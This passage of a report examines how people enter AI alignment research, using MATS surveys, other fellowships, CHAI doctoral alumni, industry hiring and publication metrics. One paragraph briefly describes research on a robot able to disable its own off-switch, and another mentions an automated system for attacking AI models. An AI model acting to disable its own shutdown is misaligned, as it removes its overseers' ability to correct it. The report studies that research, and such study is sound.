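The most negative answer came from someone who left feeling they had no place in the AI safety community, and whose interest and involvement slowed as a result. They blamed MATS only in part, and wondered whether the realisation might be for the better. People with such an experience are probably less likely to fill in a survey from the programme two years later, so there may be more of them among the 85 or so who didn't reply.

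Another worry is that alumni end up making AI systems more capable instead of safer. One of the 72 (1.4%) said they worked on capabilities. MATS first published this figure as 7%, then corrected it because it had counted people outside the survey's scope. Two more alumni from the cohorts the survey covered reported capabilities work in September 2024, after data collection had closed. Including them would give 3 out of 74, or 4%.

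### Eighteen people after the spring 2024 extension

Of 50 MATS fellows who applied for the extension that ran from April to July 2024, 36 got in. About five months after it ended, MATS interviewed or surveyed 18 of them. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some related work, and three (17%) had no job.

Few of the 18 had been hired by a safety organisation. Six were doing independent research and four were in doctoral programmes. The summary lists 6%, or one person, at technical safety organisations, while a later passage lists around 17%, which would be three people, at "established orgs". Almost everyone in an earlier survey of the group had hoped to join an existing organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI models) and did so, although one person got a technical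 job outside safety at such a lab.

The fellows' most common worry was their technical readiness. Some had read job adverts asking for three to five years of software or machine learning experience, which a few months of research can't supply. MATS thought it had partly failed the three unemployed alumni, and planned more career coaching and earlier help for people without a backup plan.

About 75% of the same group published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS gives a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed work, but describes it in one place as a share of what was published and in another as a share of the whole group. If the first is right, about 43% of the group had a peer-reviewed paper. Many fellows said that the first ten weeks were only enough to start a project, and that the extension gave them time to produce something they could show an employer.

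Eighteen people are too few to estimate a placement rate precisely, and the market for safety researchers has changed since December 2024. But the follow-up helps readers interpret the headline figures. An 80% figure for alumni working in AI safety could describe a cohort that employers were eager to hire, or one like this, in which most people were still living on grants and studentships.

### The 2025 survey and the newest totals

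MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, 106 of which it used in its published analysis. The results by type of employer are unusable as they stand. When the cohorts in its table are combined, about 95% of respondents fall under "AI safety org" and 81% under "frontier lab", so the two categories must overlap heavily, but the analysis defines neither. The summary also gives the share of respondents working at a safety organisation as 50–80% or more, while the table shows at least 83% in every cohort.

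The 81% figure for frontier labs seems much more likely to come from an error in coding the answers than from such a large change since the previous December. Timing may also have inflated the safety column, because a third of the 106 respondents had most recently taken part in the summer 2025 programme or its extension. Many of them were probably still at MATS when they answered, and some may have named MATS or their mentor's organisation as their employer.

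The analysis also asked what alumni thought MATS had done for them, and here the summary contradicts the table. It says that professional connections and a stronger résumé dominate the list and that people named skills less often. In fact, better research or technical skills came first:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
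| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

Alumni mentioned résumés, connections and references a total of 75 times, more than twice as often as skills, so they may well have gained more from becoming known to employers than from what they learned. But a mentor's reference is only worth having if the fellow did good work, so the categories can't separate the value of the reference from the value of the work behind it. MATS (2026) warns against reading the survey as unbiased, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound.

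No fuller successor to the 2024 analysis seems to have appeared. Since then, MATS has published only a short list of totals in its adverts for new cohorts. In spring 2026, it reported 527 alumni, with 80% of those who graduated before 2025 working in AI safety or security. By late summer, it reported 75% for those who graduated before 2026.

The fall comes from including a large and recent group. According to Kidd, MATS was taking about 100 fellows twice a year, so the 2025 graduates would be nearly half of everyone who had finished by the end of that year. If the older graduates stayed at 80%, about 70% of the 2025 group were in the field. They may need more time. But the rate could also be inflated. Someone who finished the main programme in summer 2025 and took a 12-month extension would have been on MATS funding well into 2026, and MATS doesn't say whether it counts such people as working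 in the field.

These totals suggest that MATS alumni made up roughly a third of the thousand or so people whom 80,000 Hours estimates were working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2025. This assumes that 100 of the 527 alumni came from the winter 2026 cohort, which leaves about 430 who graduated before 2026, and 75% of them is about 320. The true share is probably lower, because the thousand is a minimum and may leave out some of the doctoral students and independent researchers whom MATS counts. Even half the estimated share would be far above the 2% in the funder's 2023 survey.

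### Organisations founded by alumni

MATS counts more than 30 new initiatives from its alumni. In January 2026, it reported that about 10% of alumni had co-founded "AI safety organizations or research teams". By the summer, it gave the same percentage for "active AI safety startups", which should be a narrower category.

Apollo Research is the example MATS cites most often. Hobbhahn says Apollo wouldn't exist without the programme, and his explanation gives that claim more weight. In MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he says that starting an organisation is hard because the founders need to know and trust each other. At MATS, he and his future colleagues could get to know each other and watch each other's research progress without committing to anything. A part-time online course or a grant to work alone would have trouble providing that.

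Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, calls MATS the "inflection point" that set him up to become a safety researcher. As a fellow, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped organise two conferences that led to developmental interpretability, the research agenda Timaeus works on. He mainly describes his own career and, unlike Hobbhahn, doesn't say that his organisation depended on the programme.

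An unnamed respondent to the 2024 survey may have been describing the same events. They had organised two conferences on alignment and singular learning theory, the branch of mathematics behind Timaeus's approach, and ticked a box saying that the conferences probably wouldn't have happened in any form without MATS. They also ticked boxes saying that MATS had sped the conferences up by less than six months and by more than six months. These three answers can't all be true, which suggests that the respondent filled in the form quickly.

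Hobbhahn and Hoogland were both fellows in winter 2022–23 under the same mentor, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, so two of the best-known organisations to come out of MATS trace back to one stream in one cohort. Hubinger may have been an exceptional mentor, or the fellows themselves may have been exceptional. Early 2023 was also a good time to start an alignment organisation, because there were few of them. Under any of these explanations, a programme twice the size would not necessarily produce twice as many organisations like Apollo.

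Counting organisations is also difficult because more than one programme can claim the same organisation, and some organisations do advocacy rather than research. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, a former fellow, co-founded PRISM Eval, which built an automated system for attacking AI models to find their weaknesses. PRISM also appears among the organisations founded by alumni of the Pivotal fellowship, and both MATS and AI Safety Camp can claim Apollo. Another former fellow, Thomas Larsen, left a research job to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. That may have been a very good use of his time, but it took him out of alignment work.

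In autumn 2026, MATS opened a founding track that recruits people to start organisations. If the number of new organisations rises, part of the increase will come from admitting people who already planned to found one.

### LASR Labs, Astra and the smaller fellowships

Several other independent fellowships train technical researchers, and three of them publish a placement rate or something close to a list of outcomes. Comparing the three mostly shows how differently they count outcomes.

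| Fellowship | Placement rate | People it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 75% | Everyone who graduated before 2026 |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Alumni of previous cohorts |
| Astra | Over 80% | First cohort only |
| ERA | None given | 27 named alumni out of more than 200 |
| Pivotal | None given | A few employers and organisations |

LASR Labs, in London, puts participants into teams of three or four, and each team writes a paper in 13 weeks with an experienced supervisor. Three of its papers were in the main programme of NeurIPS 2025, one of the biggest machine learning conferences. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". That figure would include people who took a safety job and later left, whereas MATS counts people who are in the field now. LASR's examples of alumni jobs also go beyond research, to the EU's AI Act office and the funder Coefficient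 Giving. LASR looks for applicants who want to join a technical safety team within a year, so many of them may have been close to employable when they arrived.

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the five-month Astra fellowship. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* says that over 80% of the first cohort are in full-time AI safety roles. This claim is stricter than the others because it counts only full-time roles, but it covers a single early cohort. Kidd says that former MATS staff have since refounded the fellowship, so today's programme may be quite different from the one that produced this rate.

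Astra's best-known product is a scenario of how AI might develop. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked on it with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo during the first cohort, and Constellation says it became *AI 2027*. Such research falls outside this report's definition of alignment research, so a count of alignment papers would not include it.

ERA began in Cambridge and has supported more than 200 fellows. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 people who work on risks from advanced AI, chosen to illustrate the range of employers. The list needs checking before anyone uses it as data. It lists Claire Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but her profile on the same page says she now works at Microsoft. It also includes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote the 2026 post on how few people work on aligning superintelligence and says he doesn't work on alignment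 himself. At least one ERA fellow from 2023 thought it highly likely that they wouldn't have their current job without the programme.

Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* mentions alumni at Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and Timaeus, but not how many there are or what the rest are doing. PIBBSS, which looks for people with a PhD or similar research experience, doesn't seem to publish a placement rate either. The missing figures don't imply poor results, because small programmes have few staff to track alumni, and an honest placement rate of 60% would look bad beside a rival's loosely defined 90%.

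### How many fellows do a second fellowship?

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, published in January 2026, is the only comparison that applies one method to many programmes. In summer 2025 he collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, and his preliminary estimate was that about 80% of them were working in AI safety. When a reader was surprised that the figure was so high, Clay replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit".

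The 80% comes only from people who list the fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay thinks is between a third and a half of all alumni. Someone who has left for an unrelated career has less reason to list it. If only half of the missing alumni were still in the field, the overall figure would be 60–65%. Clay also included people who were still doing a fellowship, and it is unclear whether he counted them as working in AI safety. He was reassured that MATS had reported a similar rate, but the two figures aren't independent, since 218 of his profiles came from MATS.

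The figure also covers fields other than alignment research, since about a third of the profiles come from GovAI, Talos, IAPS and Tarbell, which prepare people for work in policy or journalism. Clay estimated that another 4.5% of the sample, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. A commenter asked which labs these were and what the people did there, because a fellowship that sends people to build more powerful models could be doing harm.

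His data on repeat fellowships are more reliable because they rely on what people list, not on a judgement about their jobs. Of the 647 fellows, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 must have done both. The number who did one after will rise as the newest fellows finish.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after |
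|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15% | 7% |
| ERA | 84 | 10% | 20% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 12% | 15% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16% | 10% |
| All nine | 647 | 12% | 11% |

ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, and for MATS it was the other way round. So ERA may work partly as preparation for other programmes, even though Clay chose the nine programmes because he thought each could lead directly to a job. Only five PIBBSS fellows had done another fellowship before and three did one after, which is too few to conclude much.

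Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows go on to do another fellowship. A commenter was more generous, suggesting that fellowships provide money and mentorship for changing careers, and that some people need six months of this support while others need three. Both could be right about different people. A physicist learning to run experiments on language models might benefit greatly from a second mentor, while someone who is ready for a job but can't find one may be using fellowships for income.

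## How many researchers came through doctoral labs and industry jobs?

Nobody has a good count, but doctoral labs have probably trained more of the people who lead alignment research than any fellowship has. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of research leads in technical safety have a doctorate, whereas only a fifth of the alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey had one. It is harder to say whether the labs recruited these people to alignment, because someone may have learned to do research in a lab but become interested in alignment through a book they read at school, or after changing their mind years after graduating.

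Fellowships that need funding have a reason to track what their alumni go on to do. Computer science departments have much less reason to count the graduates who work on alignment, and AI companies gain little by announcing that an engineer has changed teams. People who move into alignment in these ways may not think of themselves as joining a field.

### Fifteen doctoral students at Berkeley

Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *Our People* lists later jobs for 22 alumni, 15 of whom had been doctoral students. The table sorts those 15 by most recent listed job and research interests.

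| Most recent listed work | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Doing or leading technical safety research | Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer (OpenAI), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Lawrence Chan (METR), Adam Gleave (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) | 6 |
| Related research that might count | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernandez Fisac (Princeton), Smitha Milli (Meta) | 3 |
| At an AI company, team not given | Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Olivia Watkins (OpenAI) | 2 |
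| Supporting other people's safety research | Daniel Filan (MATS), Vael Gates (FAR AI) | 2 |
| Other work | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) | 2 |

CHAI's yield is 40% if only the first row counts and 73% if the next two rows count too. Sadigh and Fisac work on robots that behave safely around people, which fits a broad definition of alignment but not one limited to superintelligent AI. With only 15 people in the sample, an observed rate of 40% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 68%.

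The list is also incomplete. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) names four students who finished their doctorates in the year to April 2023. Two of them, Gleave and Dennis, are among the 15. Of the other two, Paria Rashidinejad appears on CHAI's page as a current research fellow, and Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, doesn't appear at all. Scott Emmons, who did his doctorate under Russell and now works on alignment at Google DeepMind, is listed among the affiliates. Adding these three, and counting only Emmons as an alignment researcher, gives 7 out of 18, or 39%, which is close to the strict figure.

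The biographies suggest that the lab affected its students in very different ways. Shah started a doctorate in 2014 on programs that write other programs, and joined CHAI in his fourth year because he had already become convinced that building aligned AI was important. CHAI gave him supervisors and colleagues. Filan had co-written a paper by 2016 on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals, so he too was already interested.

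Hadfield-Menell is a better example of a lab changing someone's direction. He began his doctorate in 2013, and his research turned towards safety while he was at Berkeley. He and his advisers built a mathematical model of a robot that can disable its own off-switch, and showed that the robot is more likely to let a person turn it off if it is uncertain how much good its actions will do. He might have found the subject elsewhere, though there were very few other places to find it in 2013.

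CHAI is also small. It produced four doctoral graduates in one year, while a single MATS cohort the following winter had 63 people. CHAI (2021) announced the next jobs of five people who were leaving. Only two were doctoral students, and one of them, Kurutach, went to the self-driving car company Cruise.

### Interns, and students of former students

CHAI also lists about 60 former interns, but most of their biographies date from the internship. Alex Turner, for example, appears among the interns as a fourth-year doctoral student in Oregon and among the alumni as a research scientist on one of Google DeepMind's alignment teams.

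At least six of the 60 went on to do alignment research. Besides Turner, they include Neel Nanda, who worked on interpretability at CHAI during his year of internships, and Stephen Casper, who became a doctoral student at MIT. Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Julian Yocum returned to CHAI to do doctorates. The true share must be well above 10%, since this count includes only people whose later work is easy to find. But Nanda was already interested in the field before the internship, so little of his interest can be attributed to it.

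Hadfield-Menell supervises Casper at MIT, according to ERA's *2024 Mentors*. Yocum also studied under Hadfield-Menell before starting his doctorate at Berkeley. Erdem Biyik did his doctorate at Stanford under Sadigh, came to CHAI as a postdoctoral researcher, and is now a professor. A graduate who becomes a professor can train students for decades, and most of those students would not appear on any list of CHAI's own alumni. Former fellows also become mentors, but few can offer a newcomer five years of supervision.

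Doctoral fellowships, which are grants for students who already have a place in a lab, complicate the count further. Karim Abdel Sadek, who started at CHAI in autumn 2025, has a fellowship from the Cooperative AI Foundation. If he becomes a productive researcher, the lab and the foundation could both list him as a success.

### Leech's argument that academia does more than people think

Gavin Leech, one of Arb's two directors, was a doctoral student in 2020 when he wrote *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He thought the usual estimates of the field's size, such as fewer than 100 people in 2017, left out academics whose work helps with alignment though they never set out to work on it. He classed university groups such as CHAI separately, as dedicated safety researchers.

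Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. To find how much of their work was relevant, he used four fractions:

- C, the fraction of AI research that aims to make systems more capable
- S, the fraction that aims to make today's systems safe
- CS, the fraction of capabilities work that also helps make today's systems safe
- SL, the fraction of work on today's safety problems that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI

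The relevant share of the field is then (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL). Leech also assumed that this work was worth 80% less per unit than work aimed directly at the long-term problem.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 90%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.65%, or 585 people in a field of 90,000. After the 80% discount, they are equivalent to 117 dedicated researchers, slightly more than the roughly 110 whose work appeared in a thorough review of the safety literature in 2019. If SL is only 1%, the total falls to about 12. The estimate depends heavily on how much today's safety work helps with future systems, which people in the field still disagree about.

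Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else won't help much with its core problems. He put about a 30% chance on Leech being roughly right about the relative contributions, and guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work by value. He also noted that Leech had listed nine useful academic ideas from two decades and two from dedicated researchers in 2019 alone, and that those two seemed more important to him. Leech answered that the nine were just the ones he happened to know.

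Shlegeris was probably closer to right about the core problems. But by his own guess, people left out of the usual headcounts account for 30% of the value, which would be a large omission. Leech also predicted that academia would take up alignment as AI systems improved, because solving such problems would become profitable and prestigious. Thousands of researchers now publish repeatedly on AI safety and ethics, which suggests that he was right about the direction, though many of them work on ethics rather than alignment.

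### Is a doctorate too slow?

A doctorate in machine learning takes four to six years, according to 80,000 Hours. Someone who began one when Leech's post came out would have finished between 2024 and 2026. Over roughly the same period, MATS was founded and grew to more than 600 alumni. Admission to a top-20 programme usually requires something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference, and some applicants spend a year or two as research assistants to produce such papers.

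80,000 Hours doesn't think people should treat a doctorate as pure delay. Students can do useful research during it, and the first two years of any career involve a lot of learning. Students can also leave early fairly easily if a better opportunity comes up. Chan worked at Redwood and then METR while still a doctoral student, and Hobbhahn paused his doctorate to join MATS. So a doctorate often causes less delay than its official length suggests.

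The post *The role of academia in AI safety* argues that publishing papers gives researchers quick feedback, and that universities provide the mentoring that independent researchers lack. Shlegeris's impression in 2020 was that most academics doing safety research had advisers without very good ideas about long-term alignment. Both can be true, because a supervisor can teach a student how to design an experiment without being much help in choosing which experiment matters.

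*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* points out that an academic career in alignment is easier to pursue now that the field is more popular at universities, which makes a doctorate more attractive. But other people will also pay more attention to the kind of research academics like to do, so one more student doing it may add less. For someone choosing now, the supervisor matters more than either consideration. A doctorate under someone like Hadfield-Menell is already alignment research, while a doctorate on an unrelated topic delays that work by years.

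### Why other machine learning researchers took up alignment

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who worked on alignment before it was popular, thinks his colleagues generally took up the subject because alignment methods turned out to be useful for large language models. He doesn't think most of them were motivated by fear of human extinction, or many by curiosity. The lack of curiosity surprised him, since alignment offers the kind of new and basic problem that scientists usually love.

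The change began around 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many of the things people now expect of a chatbot, but only if the user was skilled at prompting it. Getting models to use their abilities became a technical problem with obvious commercial value. Krueger remembers when professors told students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time, just as he had seen in the early days of deep learning. Within a few years, nearly everyone accepted that the alignment problem was real, though most didn't think it threatened humanity's survival. From 2021, and more so in 2022, some professors also started coming to him with serious worries about extinction.

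If Krueger is right, language models brought more people into alignment research than any recruitment programme did. These people didn't apply to or graduate from a programme, so they don't appear in any placement figures. They may not all count as alignment researchers, because Krueger thinks the methods that became popular do little to make AI trustworthy.

His account relies on his own memory, and the colleagues who came to talk to him about alignment were presumably more interested in it than the rest. Surveys from the same period support parts of his account. Vael Gates, one of CHAI's 15 doctoral alumni, interviewed close to 100 AI researchers and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment. Some said they would work on it or had already tried to, while others felt unqualified or wanted to see more published research first. These interviews took place before alignment became a standard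 topic in machine learning, so the 39% figure is far out of date.

Younger researchers seem to have been more receptive. In a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran between June and August 2022, machine learning researchers with five years of experience or less saw greater risks from human-level AI than their seniors did. Hobbhahn came to a similar conclusion after talking to more than 100 academics, and he found that explaining the problem worked better than trying to win people over. Krueger likewise remembers keen students and dismissive professors. The difference could mean that people become less open to the idea as their careers advance, or that each new generation takes it more seriously, in which case resistance would fade even without recruitment.

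The AI Impacts survey also found that researchers who had thought more about human-level AI were more likely to want society to give safety research a higher priority. Thinking about the subject may have persuaded them, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. The survey can't show which came first, so recruiters can't conclude from it that getting researchers to think about the subject will persuade them.

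In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, surveyed people about what would help them. Academics were more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry were more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships. Only 31 academics and 89 people in industry answered that question, and all of them were already interested in AI safety. The difference still makes sense, because a professor can change research topic without changing employer, while an engineer at a bank needs a new job. A good list of open problems might therefore recruit a whole lab.

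### The first safety teams and the founding of Anthropic

OpenAI and DeepMind both had people working on safety by 2017, when researchers from the two companies published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person repeatedly choose the better of two short clips of its movements. Developers later used a version of this method to train chatbots to follow instructions, which makes the paper one of the most influential in alignment.

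At least four of the paper's six authors came from doctoral research, and a fifth, Tom Brown, had been a software engineer at start-ups. Paul Christiano studied theoretical computer science at Berkeley, and Dario Amodei trained as a physicist before a doctorate in biophysics. Jan Leike and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, both did doctorates under Marcus Hutter, who developed a mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent. Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's students, later joined DeepMind's safety researchers. Hutter's lab seems to have been an important source of early researchers, but many of his other students may have gone into different work, so these three don't show what share became alignment researchers.

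In 2021, Amodei, his sister Daniela, Brown and several other people from OpenAI founded Anthropic. Another of the founders, Jared Kaplan, was a professor of theoretical physics. Chris Olah, who leads the company's interpretability research, has no university degree and had worked at Google and OpenAI. MATS and BlueDot's course began only in 2021, so neither could have brought any of them into the field.

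Founding Anthropic created far more alignment jobs than most recruitment programmes have filled. It also created many jobs making AI more capable, which some people in the field think is harmful. The company's other work is at least relevant to whether its founding counts as a success for the industry route.

Some engineers and scientists have since moved into safety without a long apprenticeship. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people do it from other quantitative fields in less than a year. It also reports two employers' rough tests for deciding whom to interview. DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview a research engineering candidate who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic said they would immediately interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, write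 a complex new feature for a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Engineers can learn to do these things in an ordinary job, and neither test requires them to have finished a safety programme.

Interpretability has been an especially natural move for people from mathematics and physics because it involves looking for structure inside a system that nobody designed by hand. Nanda has a mathematics degree, and Yocum studied physics and AI before turning to interpretability. But people with these backgrounds often go through a programme too, as Nanda did with his internships. An industry residency, such as OpenAI's six-month one, can serve the same purpose. Its overall hiring rate would be a poor measure of how many people it brings into alignment, though, since a resident could just as easily join a team that makes models more powerful.

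### Safety jobs that go to a company's own engineers

Late in 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The resulting 2026 report from MATS Research distinguishes two kinds of safety job at the leading AI companies. Researchers test new ideas, and production staff build the successful ones into customer products. The companies fill the production jobs largely from their own engineers.

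A change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests might also make it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Engineers have to improve one behavior without damaging the others, inside a large system that outsiders can't study. This work requires engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop, and existing employees already know the company's systems and standards. Someone from a fellowship has a better chance of getting a research job than one of these engineering jobs, particularly with specific expertise such as testing language models.

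MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions from interviews, so it gives no figure for how many production jobs go to insiders. The 23 interviewees also included staff of think tanks, non-profits and government bodies, and only some could speak from experience about hiring at a leading AI company. But MATS had little reason to exaggerate this finding, since it implies that MATS fellows are poorly placed to get some of the most influential safety jobs.

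An engineer who moves from a company's search product to its model safety team may never publish a paper, attend a course or post on LessWrong, and would then be missing from nearly every survey and alumni list. If, for illustration, each of the three largest AI companies had moved 50 engineers this way, the total of 150 would be almost a quarter of the 620 people McAleese counted in the whole technical field. These sources could easily miss that many people.

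### The Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships

Anthropic now recruits through its own fellowship, which it announced as a pilot for 10 to 15 people to work full time with its researchers for six months from March 2025. The company mainly wanted to help mid-career technical professionals move into safety research, although anyone could apply. Fellows weren't employees, and Anthropic aimed for each of them to produce a paper as first or joint first author.

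Anthropic said on social media in December 2025 that it had hired 40% of its first cohort of fellows full time and that 80% of the cohort had published their research as a paper (Blockchain.News, *Anthropic AI Fellows Program*, 2025). If that cohort was the planned size, Anthropic hired between four and six people. By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part in the fellowship, which now lasts four months. Anthropic says over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined it to work full time on safety, and that over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme.

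The hiring rate has therefore not fallen much as the programme has grown. The lower publication rate may partly reflect recent fellows who haven't yet written up their results. If 150 of the 200 had completed the fellowship when Anthropic published these figures, it had hired more than 50 of them. That is more than the 40 people McAleese guessed were doing technical safety work at the company in September 2025, although Anthropic may use a broader definition of safety than he did.

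Few other routes into alignment have such a clear connection to a job. MATS's 75% covers all work in AI safety or security, including work on grants, while Anthropic's 35% counts only full-time jobs at Anthropic. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows work full time on safety elsewhere, but it doesn't give a number. The total share of fellows who went on to full-time safety work could be anywhere from a little over 35% to nearly everyone.

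The fellowship works partly as a long job interview. Mentors propose projects, fellows choose and shape one, and after four months Anthropic has seen how each of them does research. The people MATS interviewed treated direct experience of working with someone as the strongest evidence in hiring. Anthropic may be using the fellowship to choose among people it could have hired anyway. But the programme doesn't require a doctorate or experience in machine learning, so it could also be opening the field to people a normal hiring process would reject. To tell how far it does either, one would need to know how many fellows had already applied for jobs at Anthropic, and how many had come from MATS or another safety programme.

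OpenAI's closest equivalent, a pilot safety fellowship announced in April 2026, is too new to have results. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows get a stipend, computing resources and mentors from the company, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. They can work alongside other fellows at Constellation in Berkeley, but they have no access to OpenAI's internal systems. The programme could prepare them well for research jobs, but it won't give them the experience with a company's own systems that production jobs require.

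Fellows who want to stay at OpenAI will also need a team to join. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved its Superalignment team and another team that worked on readiness for human-level AI.

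## How well do publications, mentor ratings and application scores identify productive researchers?

None of these measures reliably identifies the best researchers, and their results often conflict. Application scores help rule out people whom mentors are very unlikely to choose, and publications show that someone can finish a project. But in three MATS cohorts, fellows' scores on a coding test were almost unrelated to their mentors' later ratings. A senior researcher who looked back at 60 junior people found that one of the two best had seemed below average at first.

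### An unsigned analysis from inside MATS

Most of the data come from an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process, dated 10 May 2026. MATS staff almost certainly produced it, probably with an AI agent doing much of the computing. Whoever wrote it had five cohorts of applications, mentors' ratings of their fellows and a list of alumni publications. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, one of its 31 parts, mentions that Sanyu re-ran some scoring on older applications, and a MATS staff member of that name runs the application process. A technical note also refers to a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent.

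MATS wrote *Do application features predict post-program publications?* to help redesign selection for autumn 2026, and it criticises its own process quite freely. That makes the report more believable than a fundraising document, but nobody seems to have checked it carefully for consistency. One table gives 12 published fellows for one cohort and 19 for another, while the next table gives 13 and 18. The publication tracker has 584 entries, but the table's rows add up to 382 people, perhaps because fellows who stayed for an extension have two entries. The sample for one regression is given as 57 people in one place and 37 in another. None of these errors reverses a finding, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

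### Publications by cohort

MATS calls its winter 2023–24 programme 5.0, its summer 2024 programme 6.0, and so on up to 9.0 in winter 2026. A number ending in .1 refers to the funded extension that followed. The tracker lists each person under the latest stage they took part in.

| Latest stage | Fellows | With a publication | Median papers | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 14 (54%) | 1 | 41.7 |
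| 5.1 | 25 | 19 (76%) | 1 | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 (62%) | 1 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 (94%) | 3 | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 19 (70%) | 2 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 2 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 (48%) | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 (63%) | 1 | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 (14%) | 0 | 2.2 |

Comparing 6.1 with 9.0 would exaggerate any decline in how well MATS produces researchers. MATS estimates that the 9.0 fellows had about six months to publish, against about two years for the 6.0 fellows, and the 6.1 row contains only people whom MATS chose for the extension, which gave them more time for research. Combining each main programme with its extension is fairer, and gives 65% for winter 2023–24, 76% for summer 2024, 77% for winter 2025, 59% for summer 2025 and 14% for winter 2026.

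The summer 2025 fellows show the effect of time most directly. In a MATS alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025, 12 of the 33 respondents from that programme and its extension (36%) reported a publication. By the following May, the tracker listed publications for 57 of 96 fellows (59%). The two groups don't match exactly, but successful alumni were more likely to answer the survey, so the true rise was probably larger.

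The table also suggests that a few fellows account for most of the citations. The median fellow in 6.0 had one paper, and 16 of the 42 had none, yet the mean was 33 citations per fellow. In 7.0 the median fellow had two papers, but the mean was only 10 citations. Newer papers have had less time to collect citations, but one or two highly cited papers can also raise a cohort's mean without changing its median paper count. Papers and citations are different units, so these columns can't show exactly how skewed the output is. Median citations, or the top three fellows' share of citations, would show this better. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five scholars produced most of the impact.

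A publication is also weak evidence that a result is correct. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, machine learning researchers have largely abandoned journals for preprint servers, which don't require peer review. A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) checked ten alignment papers for signs of good practice and found independent verification in none. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as 28%. A larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders is planned. If the pilot is roughly right, even a well-cited paper may contain a result that nobody outside the team has reproduced.

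### Whose paper is it?

Alignment papers often have many authors. *What holds AI safety together?* covers 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 with 1,815 different authors, an average of at least nine per paper. A tracker that gives every author full credit will therefore count the same work several times. If three fellows in 6.1 shared one paper with 300 citations, it would add 900 citations to a cohort total of about 1,250.

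Dividing the credit equally is not much better, because authors contribute very different amounts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) groups its authors by the approximate size of their contribution and describes what each did. Lewis Hammond led and edited the whole report and contributed to every section, while others led a single section or helped with the editing. An evaluator would learn far more about these researchers from that list than from a citation count. But authors write such statements themselves, and a junior author may not want to dispute a senior author's account.

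Separating a fellow's contribution from their mentor's is even harder. MATS describes its selection as a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose scholars, and scholars often choose the projects. When the mentor proposes the project instead, a fellow might do excellent experiments on a question they would never have thought of. The paper would then be good evidence that they can carry out research, but little evidence that they can direct it. The difference matters because the field needs research leads as well as contributors.

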